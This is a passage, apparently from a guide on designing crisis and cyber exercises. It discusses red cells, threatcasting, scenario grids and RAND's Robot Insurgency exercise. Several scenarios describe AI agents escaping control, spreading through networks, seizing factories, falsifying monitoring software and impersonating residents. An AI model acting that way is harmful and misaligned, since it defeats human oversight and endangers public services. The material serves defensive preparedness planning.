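NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had developed exercises to counter this threat. In its scenarios the aircraft came from overseas, which gave the defenders time to identify the target and send up fighters. In one proposed scenario, a hijacked airliner from abroad crashed into the Pentagon. The planners dropped it because they considered it too unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

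Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, came closer in a paper exercise he chaired in 1998. In the scenario, terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to set the rules for using force, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution, but it revealed this gap three years before the September 11 attacks.

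The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* lists three assumptions behind the official procedure for hijackings in 2001: the hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, the FAA and NORAD would have time to consult their chains of command, and the hijackers would not be planning a suicide attack. All three were wrong on September 11, when the military received at most nine minutes' warning about any of the four hijacked aircraft.

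The 9/11 Commission observed that agencies sometimes match their abilities to their mission by "defining away the hardest part of their job". NORAD's scenarios fit this description, because NORAD had organised itself to meet an attack from overseas. But the Commission also warned about hindsight. Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of reported threats. Exercise designers have the same problem, because they can't rehearse every threat someone has imagined.

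### An early AI exercise

In 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft building in Virginia. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes it as the first of two exercises meant to gather information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents".

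The scenario was nevertheless a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Like many ordinary cyber exercises, the exercise aimed to find out what information agencies and companies should share and how they should work together. This was a sensible place to start, and CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for such incidents. By 2026, when AI agents could carry out long attacks with little human help, an exercise limited to those questions would have missed most of what makes an AI adversary different.

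### The case for rehearsing familiar threats

Threats become familiar because they happen often. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. A few months before 9/11, a former head of analysis at the CIA's counterterrorism centre wrote that "catastrophic" terrorism did not represent most of the terrorism the United States was likely to face. The record supported him, since al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans by then. But his argument was about the typical attack, and 9/11, an unusual one, caused most of the harm.

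Supporters of familiar scenarios also argue that general skills carry over. The British government spent much of 2019 preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the Covid-19 inquiry that this had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, learned more about essential supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. But the preparations also took staff away from pandemic planning, and officials paused much of that work.

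Unusual scenarios can similarly crowd out basic drills. A hospital whose staff can't find the paper forms when the computers fail should probably fix that before rehearsing anything more unusual. Aviation shows how valuable routine practice can be. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* credits training with a significant role in reducing fatal accidents from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, although better aircraft must also account for some of the drop.

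The choice between rehearsing a familiar threat and an unfamiliar one depends on how likely each is, how much harm it would do, how much another rehearsal would reduce that harm, and whether practice for one helps with the other. Suppose a region has a 50% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost €10 million. It has rehearsed this five times, and a sixth rehearsal would cut the loss by 5%, saving an average of €250,000 a year. An unfamiliar attack would cost €500 million, and a first rehearsal would cut that loss by 10%, or €50 million. Rehearsing the unfamiliar attack is then the better choice if its yearly chance is above 0.5%.

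The threshold rises if skills from ransomware rehearsals carry over to the unfamiliar attack. Suppose the sixth ransomware rehearsal would also cut the loss from that attack by 5%. Rehearsing the unfamiliar attack is then better only if its chance of happening is above one in 100. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack precisely, but the calculation is still useful because planners have to say which number they disagree about.

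### Whether practice carries over to unfamiliar crises

Some of the most direct evidence comes from flight simulators. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* describes an experiment in which 21 airline pilots, split into two groups, each had a short training session with half an hour of flying. One group knew which control problems to expect, while the other had to work out what was wrong as each problem occurred. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, found that the second group did better in a later unexpected situation. The groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so unpredictable training had no obvious drawback, although a study this small could have missed a modest one.

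*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* also recommends training with varied, unexpected scenarios. It cites Landman's work in support, so it adds little independent evidence.

These results support making practice less predictable, which doesn't require an exotic threat. A familiar problem can defeat trained people if it comes unexpectedly. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 wrongly pulled back on the controls when the aircraft unexpectedly stalled, and it crashed. The regional exercise already adds unpredictability simply by not telling players whether turn 2 or turn 3 contains the real attack. However, a pilot recovering an aircraft within minutes is a poor model for nine organisations that disagree about who is in charge.

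The response to Covid-19 is better evidence about institutions. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Taiwan drew similarly on its experience of SARS. Hallett reports that both could quickly find and isolate people with Covid-19. Real outbreaks may have made it easier for them to secure money and public support than exercises would have. Still, their preparations worked against Covid-19 because it required the same actions. Britain's influenza planning was less useful because it focused on coping with a pandemic's effects and largely neglected stopping the spread.

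Designers should judge how different two threats are by what players would have to do about them. If an AI-run attack and an ordinary ransomware attack call for the same decisions at the same pace, rehearsing both adds little to rehearsing one.

### Building a coverage table

A coverage table shows how far a programme of exercises has drifted. The planner gives each past exercise a row and records the actor, means, target, speed and goal. This invented table covers the region's last five cyber exercises and the current draft:

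| Exercise | Actor | Means | Target | Speed | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Criminal group | Fraudulent emails and ransomware | One hospital | Days | Payment |
| 2022 | Foreign state | Stolen passwords | Power company | Weeks | Disruption |
| 2023 | Criminal group | Ransomware | Regional government | Days | Payment |
| 2024 | Angry employee | Own staff access | Water company | Hours | Revenge |
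| 2025 | Criminal group | Ransomware sent through a supplier | Two hospitals | Hours | Payment |
| Current draft | Criminal group using AI | Unknown software flaws and stolen passwords | 40 systems in nine organisations | Minutes | Payment |

The draft's speed and number of targets are new, but four of the six exercises involve criminals who want money. A person chose the goal in every row, so the players have never faced an AI system acting on its own. They have also never faced an attacker whose main method is feeding staff false information.

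The planner then looks for empty cells, which are combinations that no exercise has covered. Most will always be empty, because even four possible entries in each of the five columns give 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and the region has used six. A more practical approach is to list entries that never appear in a column, then keep those that are technically possible, could do serious harm and would defeat a plan the region relies on. Red cells, fiction and futures methods can suggest entries the planner hasn't thought of.

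To find out which plans a scenario would defeat, the planner lists the assumptions behind them, as the 9/11 Commission's staff did for the hijacking procedure. The planner then writes beside each assumption the inject that would make it false:

| Assumption in the region's plans | Inject in the draft that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Leaders have time to meet before they act | The adversary takes 15 systems in 30 minutes |
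| Each organisation can call in its security firm | All nine organisations ask for the same three teams |
| Staff can contact one another by email | The adversary takes over the regional government's email |
| Monitoring software shows which systems the intruder holds | None |
| The attacker will stop if it gets what it wants | None |

An inject that defeats no assumption can still be good practice. But a scenario with only such injects is a drill, however futuristic the attacker sounds. The planner can use the blanks in the second column to see what to add.

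The region should reserve part of each year's programme for these gaps, because otherwise familiar scenarios will fill the whole programme. If the region runs four exercises a year, it could reserve one for the gaps and use the other three for basic drills and likely threats. The share is a matter of judgement, and a region that keeps failing its basic drills should reserve less.

It should also keep at least one scenario hidden from the planners in the nine organisations. A hospital planner who knows that the monitoring software will be wrong may have somebody check the machines by hand, which would make the hospital look better prepared than it is. People from outside can write the hidden scenario. A suitable group would be a red team of experts from outside government, which Hallett recommends for challenging the planning of pandemic exercises. One member of the control team who doesn't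 work for any of the nine organisations should read the scenario beforehand to check that it fits the adversary specification and won't disrupt real services.

In the regional exercise, turn 6 is the best place for the hidden scenario because it comes after the two attacks whose losses the organisers want to compare. On the morning after the attack, the monitoring software lists six systems as clean, although the adversary still holds them. The specification doesn't cover whether the adversary can falsify this information, so before play the control team adds a line allowing it and labels that line as invented. The players then choose which systems to restore and reconnect. The control team records how long a player takes to ask for a check that doesn't rely on the software, and how many restored systems the players have connected to captured ones by then.

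This exercise can't test the assumption that the adversary will stop if it gets what it wants, because the specification fixes the adversary's goal for the day. The planner can use next year's reserved place for an AI system that nobody controls.

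## Red cells, fiction and futures methods for threats without precedent

Red cells, fiction and futures methods can suggest threats that are missing from a planner's coverage table. The people who use these methods disagree about whether experts on a threat are the right people to imagine it.

### The CIA Red Cell

Within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, set up a group to imagine what terrorists might do next. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a public discussion of his book, Zenko said that the group had six or seven members and deliberately included no experts on terrorism. He argued that people who know a subject in great detail are the least likely to see another way of framing it.

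According to an article reposted on the blog Isegoria, the CIA picked the cell's members for their creativity and unusual ways of thinking. They included junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a case officer, and only one specialised in the Middle East. They worked from intelligence reports that the CIA already had, but connected the information differently. They wrote three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy". Each memo carried a distinctive stamp so that readers would not mistake it for ordinary analysis.

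After about a year, Tenet told the group to do the same for everything the agency studied, as a former member recalled in WORLD's *Red Cell insider*. The group was still working 20 years after the attacks, according to Clement in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*.

Philip Mudd, a senior manager in the CIA's counterterrorism centre, didn't object to the memos but always asked what he was supposed to do with them. The question was fair, because a memo about sinking the economy worries its reader without giving them anything to do. The CIA tried to help by timing memos to the president's schedule, so that they arrived when somebody had a decision to make. An exercise planner can do something simpler and ask the red cell to end each memo by naming a plan that the idea would defeat. The exercise can then test that plan.

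Red cells also become less surprising over time. Zenko conceded that colleagues came to expect the Red Cell to think differently. A region could avoid this by recruiting new members for each exercise. They should come from outside the planning team, since Zenko also warned that people who work together every day can't suddenly start challenging one another in a brainstorming session.

The evidence that the Red Cell improved decisions is testimony. A teaching guide from the Council on Foreign Relations lists the Red Cell's analysis before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a success, but nobody knows how the decision would have gone without it. There is better evidence that alternative analysis doesn't happen unless somebody sets time aside for it. The CIA's inspector general found that one group of counterterrorism analysts had produced only one such piece before 9/11, and the analysts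 said they had lacked the "luxury" to do more. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes a 1970s attempt at devil's advocacy that failed because the intelligence agencies never created a body or a procedure for it.

A red cell for the regional exercise might consist of a nurse, an insurance investigator, a delivery planner and two or three others who don't work in cybersecurity. They could write several one-page memos in half a day, with an outside moderator and the dependency map.

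### Threatcasting

Threatcasting is a workshop method in which participants invent a future attack and then work back from it to the present. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed it, and has used it with the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Vanatta and Johnson (2018), in *Threatcasting*, set out the procedure:

1. Experts each speak for 10 to 15 minutes about where their field is heading. Groups of three or four participants then draw up a numbered list of important points from each talk.
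2. Each group rolls a 20-sided die to choose points from the lists. It writes a story in which a particular person, in a particular place, meets a threat that follows from those points. It then looks at the same event from the adversary's side and asks what the adversary would need and what would stand in its way.
3. The group works backwards from the story. It lists "gates", which are actions the defenders could take, and "flags", which are events the defenders can't control but which would warn them that the story was coming closer.
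4. After the workshop, the moderators look for patterns across all the stories and write a report.

Groups usually repeat the second and third steps three or four times. The stories are set ten years ahead, when most participants will have new bosses and projects, so they have less reason to defend their current ones. Most participants know the field, and a few are outsiders. This is nearly the opposite of Tenet's approach, and it relies on dice rather than on a lack of expertise, as the Red Cell did. At a 2017 workshop, six experts each supplied a list of 10 to 20 points. Taking one point from each list gives about 9.4 million combinations, so no group could steer toward the future it already had in mind.

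One group at that workshop imagined a technology billionaire whose team builds an AI to distribute electricity efficiently in a city. The government hosting the team secretly uses the AI to direct a robot army, which attacks a neighbouring country's infrastructure so as to disrupt its power grid as much as possible. The scenario is useful, even if the robot army may be far-fetched, because it shows that software built to run a system well can also be used to work out how to damage it.

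*A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2017) reached a similar conclusion, that "efficiency is easy to hack", after a two-day workshop at West Point with 25 participants, including a New York police officer and a writer of X-Men comics. An attacker who knows what an automated system optimises can steer it with false data. In the report's opening story, set in 2025, attackers use hijacked household devices to overwhelm an AI-run supply chain in Brooklyn. The failure ends with a dirty bomb (an explosive that scatters radioactive material) in Manhattan.

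The flags tend to be weaker than the stories. Those from the billionaire's story included economic incentives to develop AI and the spread of advanced technology to private companies. Both were already present, so neither could have served as a warning that the robot army was coming. A flag is useful in an exercise only if a particular person could notice it on a particular day.

The Army Cyber Institute turned several results into graphic novellas, which the US Army uses to teach soldiers and their families about cyber threats, according to Defence and Security. *Engineering a Traitor* (Johnson, 2019) is about an army captain whom an AI manipulates into becoming a danger to his own side. American forces sometimes suffer heavy losses in the novellas. Natalie Vanatta, then the institute's deputy head of research, explained why in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018): "What if the next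 10 years don't look like the last 80?" Exercise writers could give the same good answer to a sponsor who wants the home side to win.

A novella needs more work before it can be run as an exercise. *Jack Voltaic 2.0* describes a city exercise in Houston for which planners from each participating organisation helped write a realistic scenario around local concerns. Most exercises get their scenarios this way.

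Nobody has properly tested whether threatcasting finds threats that other methods miss. Vanatta and Johnson suggest checking whether the flags appear when a group said they would, and a West Point cadet began building a simulation of one story. Vanatta and Johnson also write that the method could have brought people in 1935 closer than most to foreseeing Hiroshima, but nobody can check this. The ten years covered by the 2016 workshop have now passed, and attackers do use AI, as the participants expected, but many other people expected that too. The fictional bombing in Manhattan has not happened, but this is weak evidence against the method because Johnson never offered the story as a forecast.

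A more serious worry is that a vivid story feels more likely than it is. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. An invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone, yet the forecasters rated the combination about three times as likely. The invasion gave them a reason for the break and so made it easier to picture.

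Threatcasting adds such details on purpose. If a story has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 3% chance of happening, however convincing it is. In Inverse's *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare*, Johnson said the stories are meant to start a conversation about what people can do, not to scare them. That purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the bias. It is safer to estimate the chance of each step before anybody hears the story. Planners can then use the story to choose which plan to test, and base spending on the estimates.

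### Research-based fiction and the French Red Team

Other organisations leave the stories to professional writers. The American authors P. W. Singer and August Cole call their version FICINT, short for fictional intelligence. They base their stories on research and interviews, use only technologies that exist or are in development, and cite their sources. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a Chinese and Russian attack on the United States, has hundreds of endnotes. In one plotline, compromised microchips inside American weapons reveal the weapons to the enemy.

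Sceptical readers can look up each technology in the endnotes to *Ghost Fleet*, which partly answers the objection that authors borrow from films. The endnotes don't show that the technologies would work together as the plot requires. The novel reached military officers through professional reading lists, but that isn't evidence that it changed any plans. The Pentagon was already worried about suspect microchips, so the novel probably spread the idea rather than originating it.

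*Developing Impactful Wargame Narratives through Storytelling* (Gordon, Yates and Gordon, 2021) makes a broader case for fiction, arguing that a wargame is only as good as its scenario, which is a story. The three writers are a software executive, a retired Marine colonel and a former Pixar animator. They attribute Van Riper's surprise attack in Millennium Challenge to the story he had constructed about the enemy leader's position and fears, which the American staff had not thought through. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the event. Their claim that storytelling techniques help wargames reveal new trends rests mainly on Pixar's success with films.

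Two of their suggestions are useful to planners anyway. One is that a story's central idea should fit into three sentences, which is a good test of whether the players will grasp it in a briefing. The other comes from Pixar's co-founder Ed Catmull, who says that early versions of all the studio's films are bad and need protection. A red cell's ideas will also be rough at first, so the planner should have them checked in a separate meeting on a later day.

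The French defence ministry went further and made science-fiction writers part of its planning. Its innovation agency announced a Red Team in 2019, and about ten writers and illustrators then imagined threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Military staff discussed the drafts with them, and a separate group of academics, the Purple Team, advised on the science. Having outsiders invent the threats and experts check them is one way to settle the disagreement between the Red Cell and threatcasting.

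In one published scenario, people live inside "safe spheres", digital filters that show each community its own version of reality. After a biological attack, the army has to evacuate a city whose inhabitants don't all see the same emergency. A planner could use this problem today without the futuristic filters, because a public warning fails if part of the public believes it is fake.

The ministry kept some scenarios secret, so outsiders can't tell whether exercises or plans used them. The public case for the Red Team's value consists of statements from people who took part in it or paid for it.

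### Scenario grids

Planners can rely less on inspiration by building a scenario grid, a method futures researchers call morphological analysis. They choose the factors that matter most, give each a few possible values, and list every combination. They then discard combinations that contradict themselves and group similar ones.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a small example. In March 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The grid had five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition (many developers, two, or one), for 30 combinations.

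The workshop considered five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme cases because governments neglect these most. They think people are unlikely to be able to control superintelligent AI, but they included a scenario in which people can because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Exercise planners could likewise always include one scenario that tests what the sponsor is counting on.

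One of the five, "Precarious Precipice", describes a threat that can arise without an attacker. In 2030, countries that adopt AI too slowly fall behind their rivals, while those that adopt it too fast put unreliable agents into critical systems, where the agents may interact in unexpected ways. The workshop produced policy advice rather than an exercise, such as identifying areas where governments may need to limit the use of AI. The report offers this advice as a starting point for further planning.

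The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a much larger grid between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations.

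They then ruled out particular pairs and triplets of answers. The four exclusions they describe would leave 210 combinations. They grouped these into about ten storylines, which 20 outside experts helped to revise. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each. The staff therefore made most of the choices by judgement when they grouped the combinations, even though the grid looks mechanical.

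Anyone looking for unfamiliar threats should re-examine the combinations the staff excluded. The staff left out powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more to policymakers, though they acknowledge that this combination isn't unlikely. They also left out the case in which advanced AI alignment remains unsolved and AI has not automated AI research, because less capable systems would pose less risk. These exclusions kept the set readable. But whether AI had also automated research would matter little to a region under attack from a badly behaved AI agent. A planner who uses a grid should record why each excluded combination was unsuitable, and reconsider any that was merely unusual or inconvenient.

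The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes an ending called "Decentralised mayhem", in which a research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model in December 2027. Criminals and lone hackers then launch automated attacks. Their ideas are shallow, but the volume of attacks overwhelms poorly protected organisations, including municipal governments that succumb to ransomware. The regional exercise could use this scenario almost as it stands, but it is close to the draft the region already has. A method that began with 512 futures produced another ransomware attack because a grid can combine only the factors that somebody has put into it. It is therefore better to run a red cell or read fiction first, and then add the new ideas to the grid.

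The centre chose not to give its scenarios probabilities, and nobody can validate a scenario that hasn't happened. Cass-Beggs and da Mota reply that even a 5% chance of human-level AI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. That is a persuasive reason to have some plan, but a planner can't use it to choose which threats to rehearse, because the same reasoning supports preparing for any sufficiently terrible event once someone invents a small probability for it.

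### Turning a story into an exercise

Before players can respond to a story, the planner must reduce it to its mechanism, one sentence that explains how the harm comes about, without names, dates or motives. The planner then checks each event against the adversary specification and drops any that the specification rules out or that serve only the plot. If the mechanism no longer works without those events, the planner should discard the story. Otherwise, the planner asks which existing plan would deal with the mechanism, then writes the first three observable signs as injects.

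The region's coverage table showed that players had never faced an attacker whose main method was to feed staff false information. Suppose the planner gives that gap to a red cell, and it produces this story:

> On a freezing night in 2028, Marta sends the water company's last repair crew to a burst main. The crew finds a dry street, as four others have that evening. Since six o'clock an AI has been ringing the region's fault desks in the voices of real residents. It sends photographs of flooded cellars and has learned which stories get a crew sent out. The power company is looking for sparking cables that do not exist. At midnight the AI opens the valves at the treatment works and poisons the supply, and nobody is free to close them. Then it rings Marta in her dead father's voice and states its demand.

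The mechanism is that false reports use up repair crews faster than staff can check them, so a real fault has to wait. The planner can now compare the story with the region's specification:

| Event in the story | What the specification says | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rings in residents' voices | Nothing, but the earlier ruling on an imitated manager lets half of such calls succeed unless staff ring back on a known number | Keep, and add the rule |
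| It keeps making new reports | One action every two minutes | Keep |
| It attacks several organisations at once | Up to 40 targets in parallel | Keep |
| It learns which stories work | After a failure, tries another target or route | Keep |
| It opens valves and poisons the water | Cannot operate pumps or dosing equipment with precision | Drop |
| It imitates Marta's father | Nothing, and the mechanism doesn't need it | Drop |

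A film would have kept the two events that fail. Without the poisoning, the story still needs some real harm, but a water main that bursts on a freezing night can provide it without the AI's involvement. The demand for money can stay because it fits the adversary's goal, but it should come late in the exercise. If it came early, the players would recognise extortion and use a familiar plan.

Simple arithmetic can test whether the mechanism is strong enough. Suppose the water company has ten crews and each visit takes 40 minutes, including the drive, so the crews can make 15 visits an hour. An AI that makes one call every two minutes on a single telephone line makes 30 calls an hour, and if dispatchers believe half of them, the false reports keep every crew busy. With four lines, dispatchers believe 60 false reports an hour. After the first hour 45 are still waiting, so a report of a real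 burst main that joins the queue then will wait about three hours.

The calculation also shows that the adversary's speed matters less than the story suggests. A few human hoaxers could do the same to one company for an evening. AI matters if the calls continue for a week, reach all nine organisations and change whenever a dispatcher finds a question that exposes them. The exercise should therefore cover several days, with short turns only for the first evening.

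None of the region's plans fits this attack. The cyber plan starts when monitoring software detects an intruder, but this attack has no intruder, so the two-alarm rule never takes effect. Under the storm plan, managers call in every available crew, which would only send more people to dry streets. The procedure for hoaxes deals with one caller at a time.

The first signs should go to different tables, so that no group can see the whole pattern. The calls begin at 18:00.

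| Time | Recipient | Inject | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | Water company | A crew finds a dry street at an address where the caller had sent a photograph of a flooded cellar | Ring the customer's number on file, and ask what the other crews have found |
| 18:55 | Power company | The fault desk has 50 reports of sparking cables on a still, dry night, but the network's sensors show no faults | Stop sending crews on telephone reports alone, and warn the other organisations |
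| 19:00 | One hospital | Water pressure is falling on two floors, and the water company's fault desk says a crew will come in three hours | Reach somebody at the water company who can move the job up the queue |

Ringing callers back works, but it takes staff. If each check takes three minutes, a dispatcher can make 20 an hour, so checking the 120 calls from four lines would keep six dispatchers busy for an hour. If the company has only two on duty at night, the players have to decide which reports to ignore. They could send crews only where sensors confirm a fault, but older districts may have no sensors. A resident calling from a neighbour's telephone would also fail the ring-back check. Either method could leave a real leak unattended, and somebody has to take responsibility for that.

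The planner can't prove beforehand that criminals will attack a region in this way, but can test whether the steps would work. With permission from the company's managers, and on a quiet day, a few colleagues could ring the fault desk with invented leaks and cancel each visit before a crew sets out. If dispatchers already ring back every caller, the attack fails at its first step and the planner should choose another story. If they assign crews to most of the addresses, the company has a real weakness, even if nobody ever uses an AI to exploit it.

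## Writing a scenario in which an AI system acts on its own

The criminal group in the regional exercise wants money, so the players can guess at its next move. They can refuse to pay, stall, or help the police find the people behind the attack. Most of these options disappear if the region uses next year's reserved exercise for a scenario about an AI system that nobody directs.

Threats and offers work only on an adversary that has something to lose or wants something the players can give. Players facing an AI system that acts on its own may not know what it is trying to achieve, or whether it has any goal beyond a task somebody gave it. Shutting it down on one machine may not stop it, because copies can keep running on others. In the first hours, players may not know that they have an adversary, since a bad software update, a foreign state or an AI agent doing its job in an unintended way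 could all cause the same failures. If the scenario opens with the news that an AI has escaped, players will not face the decisions that people have to make before they know the cause.

The players can still call the system's developer, who may be able to explain it, and the owners of the machines it runs on, who can switch them off. The control team should have somebody ready to play both roles.

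### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of such an exercise. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

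The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

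The four groups had between 11 and 14 players each, 50 in all. Seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, whereas nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
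|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act forcefully to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. It could also start a war. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) connects AI with an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party draws two nuclear powers into a conflict. In most earlier writing, the third party is a state or terrorist group that hopes to gain from the war. An AI agent might set off the same chain of events without that aim.

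RAND's main finding, that the government needs to identify attackers quickly, comes partly from the exercise's design. Players who don't know who the culprit is for half of an exercise will naturally want to find out. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because it shows the harm a mistake would do.

Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but that label is too favourable for isolating data centres, because isolating one that hasn't been compromised cuts off everyone who relies on it. The players worried about the economic and social effects of emergency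 measures, but uncertainty about further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive action.

All four groups wanted to shut down particular infected machines without shutting down everything. They doubted the government could do this, because it would need to know which machines were in use and quickly reach the companies responsible, some of them abroad. Some players proposed physical off switches, since a compromised machine might ignore a command. The groups also wanted a fast way to analyse an AI model, trace its origin and tell an accident from an attack, but most people with that expertise work for private companies.

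In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Players also asked for backup systems for essential services, ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and a private channel to China set up beforehand. Two groups discussed whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, but neither could agree.

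Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks. The other groups' plans depended on coordinating with companies and foreign governments over those networks. A designer can make this problem harder to overlook by taking away the players' telephones at the start of the turn.

Robot Insurgency belongs to Infinite Potential, RAND's series of short exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. By October 2025, the series' nine scenarios had been run 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on it. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

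Other scenarios in the series have more published runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. There is less public evidence on how officials would respond to an AI that nobody controls.

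### What RAND's design choices gained and cost

RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the adversary didn't react to the players. Apart from small changes between runs, every group faced the same second turn, whatever it had advised in the first. For example, the agents would have been just as widespread whether a group isolated data centres at once or waited. Writing the turns in advance made the groups' answers comparable and kept the exercise short, but nobody could find out whether the advice would have worked.

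Many players concluded that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, but the script had largely determined that conclusion by setting how far the agents had already spread. The players' pessimism is therefore poor evidence about whether people could contain such an agent, though it is good evidence of what the players felt they lacked.

A reactive adversary has drawbacks too. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player compared two AI exercises, one lasting an hour and a half and the other more than six hours. The player wished that both had responded more accurately to creative strategies, but the game master had time only for quick judgements. They thought they had perhaps learned roughly as much from the shorter one. This is one person's impression, but it supports RAND's decision to keep sessions short. A designer could keep the session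 to two hours, prepare three versions of the second turn and choose one based on what the group did in the first.

The week between turns let RAND cover both how players work out who was responsible and how they respond to a known AI. But it also told the players who was responsible, so they never had to decide how much evidence was enough or which agency to believe. They also skipped the days when containment would have been easiest. An adversary with a two-minute decision cycle, like the one in the regional exercise, would complete 5,040 cycles in a week. Designers who care about containment should include part of that week in play, using one of the ways of compressing time.

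RAND also told players to assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses were much the same as today, apart from the changes described in the scenario. Officials could then rely on what they knew about their own departments, and any gaps they found were in current arrangements. But by the time an AI could seize factories, other things would have changed too. Defenders would probably have stronger AI as well, and companies might have given AI agents control of many more systems. The instruction therefore gives only the attacker more advanced technology. A line in the briefing about the defenders' AI tools would correct this imbalance without lengthening the exercise.

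RAND planned to vary the scenario in later runs, giving some players the ability to identify the attacker quickly and others better-protected infrastructure. These variations would make the difficulty of attribution a design choice and could show which investment helps most. The second turn would have to depend on the first, because otherwise the better-equipped group would face the same disaster.

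### Other exercises about loss of control

The first turn of Robot Insurgency leaves no doubt that an attack has happened. In an exercise at a Washington symposium on 8 April 2025, players instead began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). They then received signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, along with hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

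Players represented American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and some played China. The American players could question China's players and judge their answers, which RAND's players could only imagine doing. A drawback of the added plot lines is that foreign interference gives players a human culprit, and a group that finds one may stop asking what the AI is doing. One participant remarked that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. The institute published little about what the players decided, so the exercise is more useful as a model for opening a scenario than as evidence of how players respond.

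The best-documented government exercises of 2026 had human attackers. The German, Dutch and French officials who faced FlowGPT used the same two-turn method as Robot Insurgency, but in their scenario criminals were misusing the model. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials could not evaluate the model independently and had to rely on its developer's possibly biased assessment. This problem would be worse in a loss-of-control scenario, because the developer might not understand the model either.

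In February 2026, a British member of parliament asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister cited AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. The minister mentioned no exercise, although the government may have held one privately.

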